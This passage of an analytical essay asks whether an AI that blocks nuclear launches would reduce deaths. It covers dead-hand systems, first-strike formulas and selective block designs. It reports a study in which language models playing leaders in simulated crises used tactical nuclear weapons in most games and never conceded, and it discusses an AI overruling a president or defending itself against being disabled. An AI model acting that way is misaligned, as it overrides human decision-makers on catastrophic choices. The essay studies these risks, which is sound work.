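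Even so, a small chance of a very large disaster can mean many expected deaths. Suppose a boarding had a 1 percent chance of starting a great-power war, and such a war had a 10 percent chance of turning nuclear. With the death tolls used above, the boarding would cause an expected 1 million deaths from nuclear war and 500,000 from conventional war. A perfect block would prevent the nuclear deaths but not the conventional ones. It might also make a boarding more likely, if officials check their intelligence less carefully when a mistake can't end in nuclear war.

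### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The highest estimates of deaths from nuclear war include famine. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world, an effect known as nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. In their US-Russian scenario, the explosions themselves would kill only about 360 million people. But Reisner and colleagues expect fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, which would make the famine less severe.

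The disagreement is hard to settle because an experiment would require burning a city. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, finds that uncertainty is greatest about the fires and how people would respond, and that it builds up at each step from explosion to famine. The study doesn't cover radioactive fallout. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided.

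How people respond could matter as much as the soot. Countries might share food or ban exports, and farmers might switch to hardier crops or be unable to get seed. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on foods that could replace lost harvests, and predicts that the long-term effects will depend crucially on how the food system adapts.

One billion deaths is therefore a middling figure. It is probably too low for an all-out war between Russia and the United States if Xia and colleagues are right, and too high for a small regional war if Reisner and colleagues are right. The best estimate also depends on which wars are most likely. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across five rivalries, including the ones on the Korean Peninsula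 and between Israel and Iran.

### The world wars as a guide

Siverson and Ward count nine wars between major powers from 1816 to 1945, a rate of about 7 percent a year, which is slightly above the 6.2 percent break-even rate. But most of those wars killed far fewer than 50 million people. The Second World War killed about 80 million and the First perhaps 15 to 20 million. Together they account for roughly 100 million deaths in 130 years, or less than 0.8 million a year, about a quarter of the 3.1 million in the illustrative calculation.

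This comparison makes the block look better than it should, because the world's population has grown from about 2.3 billion in 1940 to more than 8 billion today. A war that killed the same share of humanity as the Second World War would now kill about 280 million people. Scaling up both world wars this way gives about 360 million deaths over the 130 years from 1816 to 1945, or 2.8 million a year. If a perfect block brought back the wars of that period, it would save few lives on balance, and a block that sometimes failed could easily lead to more deaths than it prevented.

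Assuming a return to that record is pessimistic, because it implies that nuclear weapons alone have kept the peace since 1945, which is far from certain.

A conventional great-power war today might also be far smaller than a world war. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 25 percent chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, or around 5 percent a year. If the United States joined such a war half the time, the chance of great-power war from this dispute alone would be around 2.5 percent a year, more than ten times the illustrative 0.2 percent. But a war over Taiwan might kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people, not 50 million. The 0.2 percent therefore makes sense only as the chance of a war on the scale of a world war.

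Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, could raise or lower the death toll. If machines did most of the fighting, fewer soldiers would die. But most of those who died in the Second World War were civilians, killed by massacres, bombing, hunger and disease, and robots at the front would not have saved many of them. Governments have often had to stop fighting because they ran out of soldiers or the public lost patience. A country that can replace its losses with new drones might fight for longer, and cheap drones that hunt individual people could make massacres easier. Since no great powers have fought a war like this, nobody can say whether 50 million is too high or too low.

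### Which numbers matter most

Each row of the table changes one number in the illustrative sum.

| Change | Break-even rate, perfect block | Break-even rate, one war in ten breaks the block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Chance of nuclear war 0.06% a year | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Chance of nuclear war 1% a year | 20% | 6.7% |
| Nuclear war kills 100 million | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Nuclear war kills 5 billion | 30% | 2.7% |
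| Conventional war kills 20 million | 15% | 2.5% |
| Conventional war kills 280 million | 1.3% | 0.9% |

The chance of nuclear war matters a great deal in both columns, and it is the number on which estimates differ most. The nuclear death toll matters less if the block can fail. Raising it from 1 billion to 5 billion makes a perfect block look almost five times better, but it raises the break-even rate for the unreliable block only from 2.1 to 2.7 percent, because each failure also becomes five times deadlier.

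A failure rate of one war in ten is questionable. In Williams and colleagues' survey, the median participant thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe. For an expert who started at 5 percent, that adds 10 percentage points, so roughly one such conflict in ten would end in catastrophe with no block. A block that failed in one war out of ten would therefore give hardly any protection once a war had begun. If it failed in one war out of a hundred, the break-even rate would be 5.2 percent.

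The case for a block also depends on the alternatives. The same participants thought that six modest policies would together cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about half. These included a secure communications network for leaders of nuclear-armed states and a review by each state of how its weapons might be launched by accident. Halving the 0.3 percent would reduce expected deaths to 1.6 million a year without making any country easier to invade. To do better, a perfect block would have to keep expected deaths below 1.6 million a year, and its break-even rate would fall to 3.2 percent. But the experts gave the two most popular policies only a 15 percent chance each of being adopted.

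### Expected deaths or human survival

Two futures with the same expected deaths can be very different to live through. With the illustrative figures and no block, there is about a 14 percent chance over 50 years of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, but most likely there would be no great-power war of any kind. With a perfect block and wars at the break-even rate, there is a 95 percent chance over the same period of at least one war that kills 50 million, and the average number of such wars is about three. Someone could reasonably prefer the first future because it will probably be peaceful, or the second because it rules out nuclear war.

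The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, because extinction also prevents all future generations from existing. People who share this view would judge a block mainly by how it changes the chance of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

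*Extinction of the human species* considers it unlikely that nuclear war would wipe out humanity directly. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 0.55 percent chance that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.074 percent. Both groups thought a war that killed a tenth of humanity was far more likely, at 8 and 4 percent. Dividing one set of answers by the other suggests that experts gave such a war about a 7 percent chance of ending in extinction, and superforecasters about 2 percent. (This is rough, since the medians may come from different people.)

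Permanent collapse is harder to judge because it depends on what the survivors could rebuild. Remote farming countries would have the best chance. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* models how New Zealand might feed itself through a nuclear winter without foreign trade. But a country that can grow enough food might still run out of fuel, medicines and spare parts, and nobody has tested whether an industrial society can recover from that.

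If conventional war posed no threat to human survival, a perfect block would reduce the risk of extinction however many conventional wars it caused. A block that failed in one war out of ten would cause as many nuclear wars as it prevented once the chance of conventional war reached 3 percent a year, which is not much higher than the 2.1 percent break-even rate for expected deaths. So caring only about extinction makes the case for a perfect block much stronger, but the case for an unreliable one only slightly stronger.

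But conventional war may threaten human survival in other ways. A losing government might release an engineered virus, particularly if it no longer feared nuclear retaliation, or rush a dangerous AI system into use. Suppose a nuclear war had a 2 percent chance of causing extinction and a conventional great-power war had a 0.1 percent chance. The nuclear war would be 20 times as likely to cause extinction, the same ratio as 1 billion deaths to 50 million, so the break-even rate for a perfect block would again be 6.2 percent.

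## The dangers while a block is being built, and if it fails

The break-even rates compare a world with a block and a world without one. They leave out the transition, when some governments would still have their nuclear deterrent but expect to lose it. They also cover only one kind of failure, in which a conventional war breaks the block and turns nuclear. A block could also fail in peacetime, or for one country and not the others.

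### More weapons and less time to decide

Suppose Pakistan learns that a foreign AI project will probably be able to block its warheads within two years. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect nuclear-armed states in this position to consider measures that would make an accidental or rogue launch much more likely. They aren't sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could disable a nuclear arsenal. Warheads are old technology and aren't connected to a network that an AI could hack. But a government could start preparing for a block without being sure it would work.

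The simplest way for rivals to prepare for a block is to build more weapons. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) don't expect an effective defence against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future. They still expect Golden Dome to speed up the arms race, because rivals plan for what a defence might become. They cite the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. President Putin announced new delivery systems in 2018 as Russia's response to that withdrawal.

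China's build-up is harder to attribute. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) relays the Pentagon's estimate that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Outside researchers revealed China's three new silo fields in 2021, four years before President Trump ordered Golden Dome, so that order can't have started the expansion. Earlier American defences may have contributed to it.

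Extra missiles help against only some kinds of block. They can exhaust a fleet of interceptors, but an AI that controlled a lock on every warhead could stop 1,000 missiles as easily as 100.

A state can also prepare to launch before incoming warheads land. According to the Pentagon report, China's satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of its launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three or four minutes. The missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so Chinese leaders might have 20 minutes to confirm the alert, decide and launch.

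Warning systems can give false alarms. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet system mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches and reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a false alarm and waited for confirmation, which never came. An officer who had heard that a foreign AI was about to disable the country's missiles might not have waited. An AI that was already probing the warning network might even cause the false alarm.

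If an AI could disable missiles in their silos without warning, a policy of launching on warning would not help. A government that feared this would want another trigger for launching, such as losing contact with its own forces.

### Dead hands

Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand, used a trigger partly of this kind. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed it from interviews with the Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles. Equipment there then monitored for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detected both, it sent a launch order to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. During a 30-minute flight over the missile fields, these rockets would transmit radio orders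 that fired the nuclear missiles without help from local crews.

The Soviet Union tested the system on November 13, 1984. The station sent its order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan. The missile then flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and noticed nothing unusual.

Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and the rest ran by itself. Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, described a similar sequence, but ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* adds that the system was not totally automatic. In most later accounts, officers in a bunker made the final decision. One Soviet general said Moscow had considered a fully automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous.

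Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. Yarynich argued that a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the whole leadership died. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, acknowledged the safeguards but warned that a fully integrated system of this kind could turn one accident into a nuclear holocaust.

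The United States relied more on people. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Goldstein and Salib think a government might delegate this authority again if it feared AI-guided drones could assassinate the president, who is otherwise the only person able to order a launch.

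A dead hand designed to defeat a block could be more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter needed evidence of a nuclear explosion, but a block causes none, so the new system would need a different trigger. Goldstein and Salib imagine a system that launches unless its owner regularly sends a coded signal. An AI that cut communications to prevent a launch would then cause one, unless it could also stop the missiles. A long power failure or a coup might also trigger a launch. The builder of a block would therefore have to find every such system before switching the block on. Owners might hide them, as the Soviet Union hid Perimeter, even though a secret system deters nobody.

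Goldstein and Salib also suggest that a weak state could hide a large stockpile in a remote place and threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating it there. Interceptors couldn't prevent this. But bombs exploding in a desert would produce far less soot than burning cities would, so the state would probably have to threaten radioactive fallout instead.

### When a first strike looks worthwhile

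Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for the least that a state must stand to gain before a disarming strike is worth the risk:

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *P*)*D*) / *P*

*P* is the chance that the strike succeeds, *I* is its cost, and *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails. The formula comes from setting the expected result of a strike, *PV* − (1 − *P*)*D* − *I*, equal to zero, which Tan takes to be the value of waiting. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the results are:

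| Chance that the strike succeeds | Gain needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | about 12 |
| 99% | about 2 |

Second-strike capability keeps *P* low. A project that had to locate submarines and mobile launchers would raise *P* long before it could block every weapon. The government running the project could then use the half-finished system to guide a disarming strike, even if it had intended the finished block to apply to every country.

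Waiting is not free, however, for a state that expects to lose its deterrent. If *W* is the loss it expects from waiting, the threshold falls to

(*I* + (1 − *P*)*D* − *W*) / *P*

A weak state with a 10 percent chance of success would strike for no gain only if *W* reached 91, which is almost as bad as suffering nuclear retaliation. Losing its leverage in a border dispute would not be nearly that bad, though the prospect of conquest might be. So "use them or lose them" is a poor reason for most states to start a nuclear war, but they would have a better reason to threaten one in the hope of stopping the project.

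The stronger state may be the more dangerous one. With a 90 percent chance of success, it would strike even for no gain once *W* reached 11. That could happen if it saw an 11 percent chance that its rival would strike first and do 100 units of damage. The rival can work this out too, which gives it more reason to strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that fear of a first strike might make states quick to strike in a crisis even if the fear was unjustified.

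The formula also treats every strike as a complete success or a complete failure. In practice, a strike that missed one submarine would bring less retaliation than one that missed ten, which makes striking more attractive than the table suggests. Moral reluctance and a leader's doubt about whether *P* is 90 percent make it less attractive.

Tan's main subject is a race between two states to deploy AGI, and the same reasoning would apply to a race to build a block. If the AI went badly wrong, it would harm the state that had waited as much as the state that had deployed it. The damage therefore drops out of the comparison between going first and going second, and a state deploys once the prize is worth

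*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*A*)

*A* is the chance that the AI works as intended, and *S* is the share of the benefit that goes to the loser of the race. If *I* is 1, *A* is 50 percent and the loser gets nothing, a state in the race would deploy the AI for a prize worth 2, however bad a failure would be. If the state had no rival and would lose 100 from a failure, it would wait until the prize was worth 102. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region".

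A one-sided block is a race of this sort, because the loser gets nothing. But if a universal block benefited both states almost equally, *S* would be close to a half and the threshold would be very large, because neither state would gain much by going first. If a builder could convince its rival that the block would bind them both, the rival would have less reason to rush out an unsafe system of its own.

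### Attacking the project

A threatened state could also attack the project itself, by hacking it or bombing its data centres. Some strategists want to make such sabotage a settled policy between AI rivals. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have fought preventive wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but they doubt that fear of superintelligent AI would easily cause one. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity".

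That last reason would not apply to a project whose announced purpose was to disable other countries' nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a country still building its block would have its own nuclear deterrent, so bombing its data centres would be extremely risky. A less direct target would be Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China already claims.

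### Slow submarines and fast AI

The danger during the building period depends partly on how fast the project moves. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that military planning has relied on weapons and science advancing at compatible speeds, and that AI will end this. Its example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match what the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years.

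Nuclear forces change much more slowly. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take about ten years. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020, and Generous and colleagues give 2031 as its planned completion date. If an AI learned to track today's submarines in 2027, a replacement begun in 2028 and built at the same pace would not be ready until 2039, not counting design time.

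The safest responses are among the slowest to put in place. One is a submarine that nobody can find, which lets a government sit out a crisis without firing. In a few weeks, a government can only take steps such as loading more warheads onto its missiles, raising their alert level or authorizing more officers to launch. The faster the AI project moves, the more its rivals have to depend on these riskier measures. Generous and colleagues propose keeping a wide variety of weapons ready, including types that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all. They admit that this could set off a destabilizing arms race.

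Some kinds of block would also take time to manufacture, so rivals could respond to a fleet of interceptors by building new hardware of their own. But a block made mostly of software could be ready before they had built anything.

### When a finished block stops working

Suppose the block has worked for ten years and an Indian army is now outside Lahore. If the AI shuts down everywhere, Pakistan's warheads become usable just as its government is losing the war. India might withdraw at once, or it might try to destroy the warheads before Pakistan could get them ready.

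After ten years without a purpose, the weapons might also be in a dangerous condition, because crews would be out of practice and governments might have moved the warheads into central stores. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) warned against separating warheads from their missiles even in ordinary times, because an enemy can then disable the force by destroying the missiles, the stores or the transport between them. States could therefore regain their nuclear weapons without regaining a second-strike capability.

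A secret failure could be worse. A government that found a way around the block would have the world's only usable nuclear weapons, and nobody else would know. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had an independent 1 percent chance of doing this each year, the chance that at least one would succeed within ten years would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 percent. With a 0.1 percent chance each, it would be about 9 percent. The monopoly might not last, because threatening anyone with the weapons would reveal that the block could be bypassed.

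### Schelling's nervous world

In his essay on complete nuclear disarmament, Schelling asked why anyone should expect a world without nuclear weapons to be safer. The world had none in 1939, yet by 1945 the United States had invented, built and used them, taking about five years to make the first two. India already knows how to make them and might need a few weeks or less.

Schelling thought the material would be easy to hide. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator, and the water in a well would conceal its radiation. Responsible governments would keep some in case of war and assume that others had too. When war looked likely, they would all hurry to build weapons. The first to succeed might bomb its enemies' nuclear facilities and demand surrender, or threaten to bomb the facilities unless its inspectors were let in. Schelling wrote, "Every crisis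 would be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war." He allowed for one way out, a hurried agreement under which both sides would rearm to small, inspected arsenals.

If the block left the warheads intact, governments would not need to build new bombs and would compete to get around the AI instead. If the AI had also destroyed the warheads, it would have to watch for rebuilding. The Stimson Center's *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* (2010) suggests a realistic standard for this monitoring: detecting militarily significant violations early enough for other countries to protect themselves.

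*Freezer Burn, Part I* (Bollfrass 2009), a reply to Schelling, lists three ways a state could cheat. Taking material from declared stocks would be obvious immediately. Secret production would probably be discovered fairly quickly, as Bollfrass says every covert programme so far has been, though nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden. Only the nine states that already have nuclear weapons could keep back old weapons or material, and inspectors could check most of their declarations with confidence. The exceptions are Russia and the United States, which produced so much material that even thorough inspection would leave several hundred bombs' worth of uncertainty. Either could probably hide enough for several dozen bombs.

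An AI might do better than human inspectors, but it could not stop every step in Schelling's race.

| Step | What an AI that watches for rebuilding could do | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding plutonium before the block begins | Compare old production records with declared stocks | Russia and the United States could still hide some |
| Producing new material | Probably detect the plant and disable it | A small plant might escape notice |
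| Assembling a bomb from hidden material | Look for the specialists and guards involved | It might have only days to act |
| Bombing a rival's laboratories with conventional weapons | Nothing, since its only task is to stop nuclear use | Governments could keep such plans ready |
| Disabling the AI | Defend itself, or move its work elsewhere | The AI becomes a target at the start of a war |

The better the AI is at blocking the other routes to a bomb, the more a government losing a war would gain by disabling it. Data centres, satellites and power stations would replace laboratories on the target lists Schelling described, and each side would worry that the other would strike first. An AI that could only report rebuilding would be a less valuable target, but its report that one country had started could set off the race that Schelling feared.

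### Replies to Schelling

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, argues that a handful of bombs would be less useful than Schelling assumes. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but wars end when armies are beaten. The Confederacy fought on after Sherman burned Atlanta, until its armies faced certain defeat. But Japan surrendered within days of losing two cities to atomic bombs, though historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed. A government with no way to retaliate might also give in to a nuclear threat even if its army was undefeated.

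Bollfrass also expects disarmed powers to get on better and to have a strong system for punishing cheats, because they would not have agreed to disarm otherwise. This is reasonable for a treaty but not for an imposed block, which would not make India and Pakistan trust each other any more than they did before.

Sagan (2009) argues in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* that governments with large arsenals can be complacent about a new nuclear-armed state because they expect to deter it. Without usable weapons of their own, they would have much more to fear from even a small violation, and so a stronger motive to stop it. This reason for optimism does not depend on trust, and it would also apply under an imposed block.

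Sagan also thinks that the ability to rebuild could keep the peace, since a state that rushed to rearm would know that others might follow. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces this idea to an American plan of 1946 for an international authority to run the world's nuclear plants. The plan would have spread dangerous plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could seize theirs. The writer Jonathan Schell later summed this up as "factory would deter factory". The British strategist Michael Quinlan objected that it would be imprudent to count on so much foresight from every government. Sagan answers that a world with many nuclear arsenals needs just as much foresight, and that mistakes there have worse consequences.

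Sagan's argument is more convincing in peacetime, when a government has time to consider how others would respond, and Schelling's is more so once a war has begun and one side expects to lose it. An AI that prevented all rebuilding would end the race to rearm that worried Schelling, but it would remove the fear of a rival's rearmament, which Sagan hoped would restrain everyone.

### All at once or step by step

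If a block came into force everywhere without warning, no government would have time to enlarge its arsenal, build a dead hand or bomb the project. But the project would have to stay secret until the end. A rival that discovered it halfway would have good reason to suspect a one-sided block, since the builder had told nobody. The block might also set off existing dead hands. Countries that had counted on nuclear danger, like the city's defender in Schram's model, would have no time to build the larger armies they needed.

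Announcing the block years ahead would give countries like Pakistan time to strengthen their armies. It would also help the AI find out how many weapons exist. In a 1996 paper that Bollfrass quotes, the physicist Steve Fetter recommended that states exchange data on their warheads long before they disarm, because a government with thousands of them has little incentive to lie. But an early announcement would also give every state time for the dangerous preparations described above.

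A block that improved gradually would also affect countries unequally. The table shows the chance that no warhead would get through if a state launched its whole stockpile, assuming that whether the block stopped one warhead didn't affect whether it stopped another.

| State | Warheads | Block stops 99% | Block stops 99.9% | Block stops 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 60 | 55% | 94% | 99% |
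| Pakistan | 170 | 18% | 84% | 98% |
| China | 620 | 0.2% | 54% | 94% |
| Russia | 4,400 | almost 0% | 1% | 64% |

When the block stops 99.9 percent of warheads, North Korea would have lost most of its deterrent and Russia hardly any. For a time, only the countries with the biggest arsenals could make a credible nuclear threat, even though the AI treated every warhead alike. Russia and the United States could avoid some of this imbalance by first cutting their stockpiles to the size of the other nuclear powers' stockpiles.

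Whoever builds the block could also announce it early but switch it on everywhere on a single date, once it works against the largest arsenal. Weaker countries would have time to prepare, and no state would lose its deterrent before the others. However, the date would also be a deadline for anyone thinking of attacking the project or using nuclear weapons while they still worked. This would probably be the safest way to introduce the block if the nuclear-armed states had agreed to it. Without that agreement, they would mainly learn from the announcement how long they had to stop it.

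## Designs that block some nuclear use and keep deterrence

Many of these dangers exist because a complete block would remove the nuclear deterrent that weaker states depend on. A more selective AI could stop some nuclear launches and allow others, in the hope of preventing most nuclear wars while still deterring invasion. The test for each design is whether an Indian government would still hesitate to invade Pakistan and attack Lahore.

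### Blocking only accidents and rogue launches

In the most modest design, the AI would stop any launch that lacked a valid order from the country's leader, such as one caused by a faulty circuit or a rebellious crew. Pakistan's leaders could still use nuclear weapons against an invading Indian army, so India would still have to fear that they might. But either country could still start a nuclear war on purpose.

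False alarms are harder to deal with, because a president who believes one gives a valid order. To stop that launch, the AI would have to overrule the president about whether missiles were coming. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a debate over whether AI would make warning systems more reliable. AI could process far more sensor data than people can, but there has been no large nuclear war to train it on. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets gave it mostly data that fitted their fears, and its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise.

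A simpler AI could hold every launch for 45 minutes without judging anything. If a false warning had prompted the order, no warheads would land during the delay, and the president could cancel it. The delay would hardly weaken a nuclear threat meant to deter an invasion that takes days. But it would leave missiles in silos exposed to a real attack, so countries with submarines would find it easier to accept. In *A New Nuclear Triad*, Turner (1998) supported a version that needs no AI. The United States would remove parts from its missiles and store them separately, and Turner, an admiral and former director of the CIA, hoped Russia would do the same.

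Even this design would weaken deterrence somewhat, because some of the fear that deters an attack is fear of launches that nobody chooses. In the earlier example, the escalation risk is 5 percent and India attacks if it falls below 3 percent. If 4 of those 5 points come from a deliberate Pakistani decision, then with accidents blocked, attacking is worth −10 to India and it does not attack. If only 2 points do, attacking is worth +10 and India attacks. Pakistan's threat is probably mostly deliberate, since an Indian army in Lahore could endanger all of Pakistan. The American guarantee to Estonia probably depends more on chance, as Schelling thought the guarantee to West Berlin did.

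### Allowing retaliation but not first use

A stricter AI would block all first use but allow retaliation, turning a no-first-use pledge into a rule that no government could break. Pakistan could not use nuclear weapons against Indian tanks, so India would be as free to invade as if all nuclear use were blocked. The rule would also remove more deterrence than a pledge like China's, because an invader can't be sure that a pledge will be kept.

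If the AI is designed to block every first use of nuclear weapons but allow retaliation, permission to retaliate matters only if the AI fails, since otherwise there is no nuclear attack to retaliate for. The permission would still be valuable as insurance, because a government that secretly got around the AI would gain much less if its first nuclear explosion unlocked the victim's arsenal.

To keep this insurance, countries would have to maintain warheads, crews and submarines for an event that the AI is supposed to prevent. The weapons would also have to survive a first strike, because the AI could detect one most reliably by waiting for an explosion. India could also destroy Pakistan's launchers with conventional missiles, and the AI would not let Pakistan respond with nuclear weapons because India had not used any.

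Turner thought the United States would give up very little by renouncing first use. It had considered nuclear options in Korea, the Cuban Missile Crisis, Vietnam and the Gulf War, and never came close to using them. In 1991 General Colin Powell had a plan drawn up for tactical nuclear strikes on the Iraqi army, and found it so unnerving that he had it destroyed. This is a good argument for a country with America's conventional forces. Turner also dismissed the idea that Russia needed nuclear weapons to make up for its weakened army, since they couldn't solve problems such as Chechnya. But Pakistan wants them to counter India's larger army, which is a different kind of problem from Chechnya.

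### An exception for national survival

An AI could instead permit nuclear use only when a state's survival was at stake. India would still have to fear a nuclear response if it tried to conquer Pakistan, but not if it took a small piece of land. In the earlier table of India's options, seizing a border strip would be worth 18 instead of 8 because it would carry no nuclear risk. If the AI treated the loss of Lahore as a threat to Pakistan's survival, marching on the city would still be worth −20, so India would seize the strip. If the AI did not, the march would be worth 30, and India would march on Lahore.

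It is hard to define in advance what should count as a threat to a state's survival. Pakistan might survive without Lahore, while Israel is so small that a single lost battle could be fatal. A dictator would probably claim that the fall of the government meant the end of the state. If the designers published an exact rule, an invader could stop just short of triggering it, which is one reason governments keep their own conditions for nuclear use vague. If the rule were vague, the invader would have more to fear, but the AI would have to decide during a war whether to allow a nuclear strike.

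Both sides would try to influence that decision. Pakistan might exaggerate its losses or even leave the road to its capital undefended, and India would conceal how far it meant to go. Singer (2026) points out in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that it has proved very difficult to build AI systems that opponents can't mislead by manipulating their data. Even a decision based on accurate data could be dangerous, because if India saw that the AI was about to unlock Pakistan's weapons, India would have a last chance to destroy them while they were still locked.

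### Language models in simulated crises

No one has tested an AI as a judge of national survival, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how language models behave as leaders in a nuclear crisis. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games against each other or against copies of themselves. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

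One model's behaviour changed greatly with the scenario, which is the most worrying result for a survival exception. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, it was told that defeat would end its government and the nation's independence. It mostly held back until turn 19 of 20, then chose several nuclear strikes on military targets, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios. Still, if the description of a crisis matters this much, a government that wanted its weapons released would word the description to get that result.

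Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it. A design that blocks only accidents would have prevented the two accidental escalations, but hardly any of the tactical strikes.

Payne also found that using nuclear weapons rarely made the opponent back down. There were 28 turns on which a model used them and the game continued, and the opponent de-escalated after only 4 of these, or 14 percent. (The paper's main text gives 18 percent for the same threshold.)

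This is weak evidence against nuclear deterrence. Every game started with a crisis already under way, so the results leave out crises that fear of nuclear weapons would have prevented. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the player who took the more aggressive action gained territory, and territory usually decided the winner. Threats against cities earned their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. A real leader would also have had to consider the deaths of millions of citizens.

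Singer objects to studies like this one on the grounds that political leaders will not let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or follow its advice against their own judgment. In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. This is a good reason not to read the games as a forecast, but it is less reassuring about a survival exception, which would give a machine part of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of the findings firmly. Newer models have also replaced the three that played.

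### Letting a few launches through

An AI could avoid having to judge whether a state's survival is at stake by stopping most nuclear attacks but letting some through at random, so that an invader could never feel safe. This would be an engineered version of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance."

The table shows how India's decision about Lahore would change, if Pakistan was as likely to order a nuclear attack as before.

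| Share of nuclear attacks the AI lets through | Escalation risk | Result for India if nuclear war costs it 1,000 | Result for India if nuclear war costs it 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | −20 | −470 |
| 60% | 3% | 0 | −270 |
| 10% | 0.5% | +25 | −20 |
| 6% | 0.3% | +27 | 0 |
| None | 0% | +30 | +30 |

With the original figures, the AI would have to let through more than 60 percent of attacks to deter India, so it would offer little protection. Letting through a small share would deter India only if it expected a nuclear war to be hundreds of times worse than the conventional fighting.

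Pakistan might also become more willing to order an attack, because the order is easier to give when the attack will probably fail. If Pakistan were certain to order one, letting just over 3 percent of attacks through would be enough to deter India, even with the original figures. But the AI would have to choose at random only once per war whether to let attacks through, because if Pakistan could try again every day with a 3 percent chance each time, the chance of at least one success would pass 50 percent on the 23rd day.

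The AI could also decide at random whether to block each warhead. If each of Pakistan's 170 warheads had a 0.5 percent chance of getting through, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one did. In that case, India would probably lose one or two cities instead of most of them. Far fewer people would die, but the threat would also deter India less.

All these versions preserve deterrence by leaving a real risk of nuclear war. Suppose the AI keeps the risk at 3 percent per war, and ten wars happen anyway because governments miscalculate. The chance that at least one turns nuclear is 26 percent, compared with 40 percent if each war carries the original 5 percent risk. The designers would have instructed an AI that could prevent those nuclear attacks to let some of them happen.

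### Are automated threats easier to believe?

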